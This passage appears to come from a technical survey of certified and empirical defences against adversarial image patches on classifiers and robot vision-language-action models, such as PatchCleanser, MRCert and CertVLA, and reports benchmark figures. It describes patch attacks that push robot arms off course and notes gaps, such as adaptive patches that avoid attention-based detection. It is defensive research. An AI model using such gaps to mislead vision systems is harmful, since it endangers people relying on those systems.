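Voting has improved since 2021. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists three later voting defences with 69 to 71 percent clean accuracy and 38 to 41 percent certified accuracy for a 32-pixel patch. These use vision transformers, which handle missing parts of an image better. Voting could improve further with larger models, since it relies on the same ability that let them recognise military vehicles through narrow slits.

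### The contribution of occlusion training

With both methods, certified robustness to patches depends on how well the model handles ordinary occlusion. PatchCleanser can certify an image only if the model recognises the object under every pair of masks, and each pair can hide up to 16 percent of the picture. Band voting requires the model to classify enough narrow strips of the image correctly. In either case, a model that is better at recognising partly covered images allows a larger share of images to be certified, even if its accuracy on whole images stays the same.

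Xiang and colleagues measured this by training models with and without a form of cutout that hides two 128-pixel squares in each 224-pixel image. The table gives certified accuracy without and with cutout training. The patch covers 2 percent of the image for ImageNet and 2.4 percent for the other two datasets. The ResMLP network mixes information between tiles without attention.

| Model | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
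|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 41.6% → 53.0% | 39.4% → 78.8% | 0.9% → 65.3% |
| Vision transformer | 59.4% → 62.1% | 77.5% → 89.1% | 18.4% → 71.7% |
| ResMLP | 53.1% → 53.8% | 62.0% → 78.0% | 8.8% → 57.0% |

These gains are much larger than cutout's usual effect on clean accuracy. On SVHN, the ResNet's clean accuracy rose only from 96.6 to 96.9 percent, while the share of images with a proof went from almost none to nearly two thirds. Without cutout training, the network must have failed on at least one pair of masks for nearly every image. A mask can easily hide the stroke that separates a 3 from an 8, and little else in the image distinguishes the two.

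When cutout is meant to prepare a model for real obstacles, it matters whether the model learns to use wider context or only gets used to blank squares. For a masking defence, getting used to them is enough, because the defender chooses the shape and fill of the masks and can train the model on exactly those. The smaller gains on ImageNet suggest that this familiarity helps only so much, especially for a vision transformer that already copes well with missing regions.

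The share of images certified also depends on the object. Xiang and colleagues certified every test image of a hamster or an African hunting dog, but only 4 percent of the images of a screen or an Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed. The share was generally lower for small objects, since a mask can hide them completely.

### What the proofs assume

PatchCleanser's proof holds only if the attacker uses a single patch that fits inside a square of known size and leaves every pixel outside it unchanged. Certified accuracy falls as the defender allows for larger patches. With a vision transformer on ImageNet, certified accuracy was 46.1 percent for a patch 64 pixels wide and 20.5 percent for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. Accuracy on unpatched images stayed above 80 percent even at the larger size, so a defender can prepare for large patches without losing much of it.

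The defence can handle other patch shapes and multiple patches by using more masks, but the guarantee then covers fewer images. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2 percent for one square patch covering 1 percent of the image, 49.8 percent for any rectangle of that area, and 45.8 percent for two 1 percent squares anywhere in the image.

The size limit is in pixels of the model's input, so whether a printed patch falls within it depends on the patch's distance from the camera. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and takes square images 1,120 pixels wide, which the system shrinks to 224. A poster 20 centimetres wide then appears 20 pixels wide at 2 metres and 40 pixels wide at 1 metre. A certificate for 32-pixel patches would cover the poster only when it is at least 1.25 metres away. A printed patch can also change pixels outside its own outline, for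 example through a reflection or a shadow, and the proof doesn't cover those changes.

Certified accuracy is also an average over labelled test images. It estimates how often the defence will withstand any allowed patch on similar images, but it does not guarantee that the defence will work on a particular new image.

### Certifying an image that may already have a patch

When a system is in use, the correct label is unavailable and the image may already contain a patch. The system could replace the correct label in PatchCleanser's test with the model's prediction for the unmasked image, and certify the image if every pair of masks gives that same prediction. Zhou and colleagues prove that this test never certifies a successfully attacked image whose clean version would have passed. The patch changes the prediction for the unmasked image, but masking the patch restores the original prediction,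 so the two differ.

Their method, MRCert, uses separate tests for clean and patched images. It certifies an image as clean if every choice of three masks gives the same answer as the unmasked image. Otherwise it looks for a first mask M_1 whose answer survives every choice of three further masks. With f for the model and x̂ for the image it receives, the condition is:

f(x̂ with M_1, M_2, M_3 and M_4) = f(x̂ with M_1), for all M_2, M_3 and M_4

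An attacker can't fake this agreement, because one of the further masks always covers the patch. The remaining two make it possible to prove that a second patch wouldn't change the result either. The certificate therefore guarantees that the defence gives the same answer as it would for the clean image.

The table gives results on clean ImageNet images. PatchCURE is a successor to PatchCleanser, and VOT is one of the newer voting defences. The last column gives the share of images that would still get a correct answer and a certificate after an attacker added any allowed patch.

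| Defence | Patch width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified after any patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 16 pixels | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| PatchCURE | 16 pixels | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 16 pixels | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| VOT | 32 pixels | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |
| PatchCURE | 32 pixels | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| MRCert | 32 pixels | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

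MRCert provides an extra certificate, but its ordinary certified accuracy for a 32-pixel patch is almost 14 points below PatchCURE's. When Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 images with 32-pixel patches, PatchCURE returned the correct label for 62.2 percent and MRCert for 49.0 percent. PatchCURE is therefore the better choice for a system that must always act on an answer, while MRCert suits one that can stop or ask a person when it has no certificate.

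A certified answer can still be wrong, because a defence that misclassifies the clean image can certify the same mistake on the patched one. Certification also takes time. Certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics processor, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser.

### Defences for robot models

Robot models are harder to protect than classifiers, partly because their outputs are movements instead of labels. Of three methods from 2026, one edits the image, one changes the model's internal signals, and one extends PatchCleanser's proof to movements.

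RECLAIM edits the image, targeting regions that persistently attract the robot model's attention, after discounting attention explained by the position of the arm and gripper. It tries nine edits, including grey fill, blur and inpainting. An edit qualifies only if it draws attention away from the region and a different kind of edit has a similar effect on attention elsewhere. Among qualifying edits, RECLAIM favours those that reduce attention to the region most and make the model more certain of its next movement. It repeats the full search every 20 steps and reuses earlier choices that still work.

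Zhu and colleagues tested the defence on OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator, using a patch that pushes the robot arm away from the correct movement. The table gives task success and the average time per step.

| Defence | Success with patch | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 265 ms |
| PAD | 40.8% | 2,420 ms |
| RECLAIM, grey only | 37.5% | – |
| RECLAIM, inpainting only | 47.9% | – |
| RECLAIM, all edits | 52.9% | 549 ms |

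Success without a patch or a defence was 68.8 percent, so RECLAIM recovered about three quarters of the loss. Each full search causes a pause of almost 6 seconds, much longer than the average time suggests and too long for a robot handling moving objects.

The inpainting result seems to contradict Bunzel and Gelbing, but the two comparisons differ. RECLAIM inpaints by extending the surrounding pixels inwards, without a diffusion model that could invent objects. The grey-only version located the patch less accurately, and its grey fill was only 80 percent opaque, so some of the patch remained visible.

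RECLAIM sometimes removes harmless things. It lowered the robot's success rate from 67.9 to 59.2 percent when a plain grey square was in view, and from 50 to 30 percent on the longest tasks without any patch. Zhu and colleagues tried four kinds of patch attack, but they made the patches in advance. An adaptive attacker might design a patch that misleads the robot without attracting so much attention.

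In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) intervene inside the model, much as Dyslexify does for misleading text in CLIP. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's internal signals into separate features, and found a feature that became active when a patch appeared. The defence weakens that feature only when a simple classifier detects signs of an attack.

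The patches appeared intermittently during each task. With ten appearances, the defence raised the success rate of π0.5, a successor to π0, from 26.0 to 32.4 percent. With three, the rate rose from 46.8 to 49.2 percent. Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so the smaller gain could be due to chance. The larger gain is also uncertain, because the success rate was lower, at 29.2 percent, when the researchers told the system exactly when the patch was present instead of using the imperfect classifier.

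Leaving the intervention on all the time cut success without a patch from 54.4 to 35.2 percent, so the robot must also need the suppressed feature for ordinary work. When the classifier controlled the intervention, success without a patch stayed at 54.6 percent, but on SmolVLA, a smaller robot model, it still fell from 41.4 to 36.6 percent. The method is still untested on unfamiliar attacks or a physical robot.

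Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, extend PatchCleanser's double masking to robots. Two masked images almost never produce exactly the same movement, so CertVLA accepts small differences. Let A_i be the movement the model chooses with mask i in place, and A_ij the movement after adding mask j. The defence accepts A_i if:

d(A_ij, A_i) / Q_ij ≤ τ, for every second mask j

Here d measures the difference between two movements, and Q_ij is a high but normal value of that difference in clean runs. The tolerance τ also comes from clean runs. In the main tests, Lu and colleagues set it so that a clean run would have at least a 50 percent chance of passing at every step. A looser tolerance would accept more runs but allow the patch more influence.

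One of the second masks always removes the patch, so an accepted movement is close to one that the model would have chosen without seeing the patch. If the defence accepts every movement in a run, the guarantee covers the whole run, even if the patch moves between steps. Proving that the robot completes the task requires the further assumption that movements within the tolerance always lead to success.

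The table gives average success on LIBERO under patch attacks. The last column counts only successful runs in which the defence accepted every movement.

| Model | Success with defence | Certified success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, trained further with masks | 94.0% | 82.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% |

Certified success is a weaker guarantee here than certified accuracy is for PatchCleanser, because it counts the runs that passed under the patches tested and isn't a lower limit for other patches. If no mask passes, the robot makes an uncertified movement, and a different patch could make that happen more often. The comparison also lacks success rates for the same attacks without the defence. Transferred patches had little effect on π0 in earlier tests, so high success with the defence doesn't necessarily mean it prevented many failures.

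The defence also multiplies the computation. With 64 masks, one of the settings tested, the model must process more than 60 masked images for each decision even if the first mask passes, and over 4,000 in the worst case. Success fell as the masks grew, particularly for OpenVLA-OFT, so the model's tolerance of occlusion again limits the defence.

A real robot arm running π0.5 completed nine of ten attempts without a patch, four with a patch and six with the patch and the defence. Three of those six were certified. With only ten attempts per condition, the difference between four and six successes could easily be due to chance.
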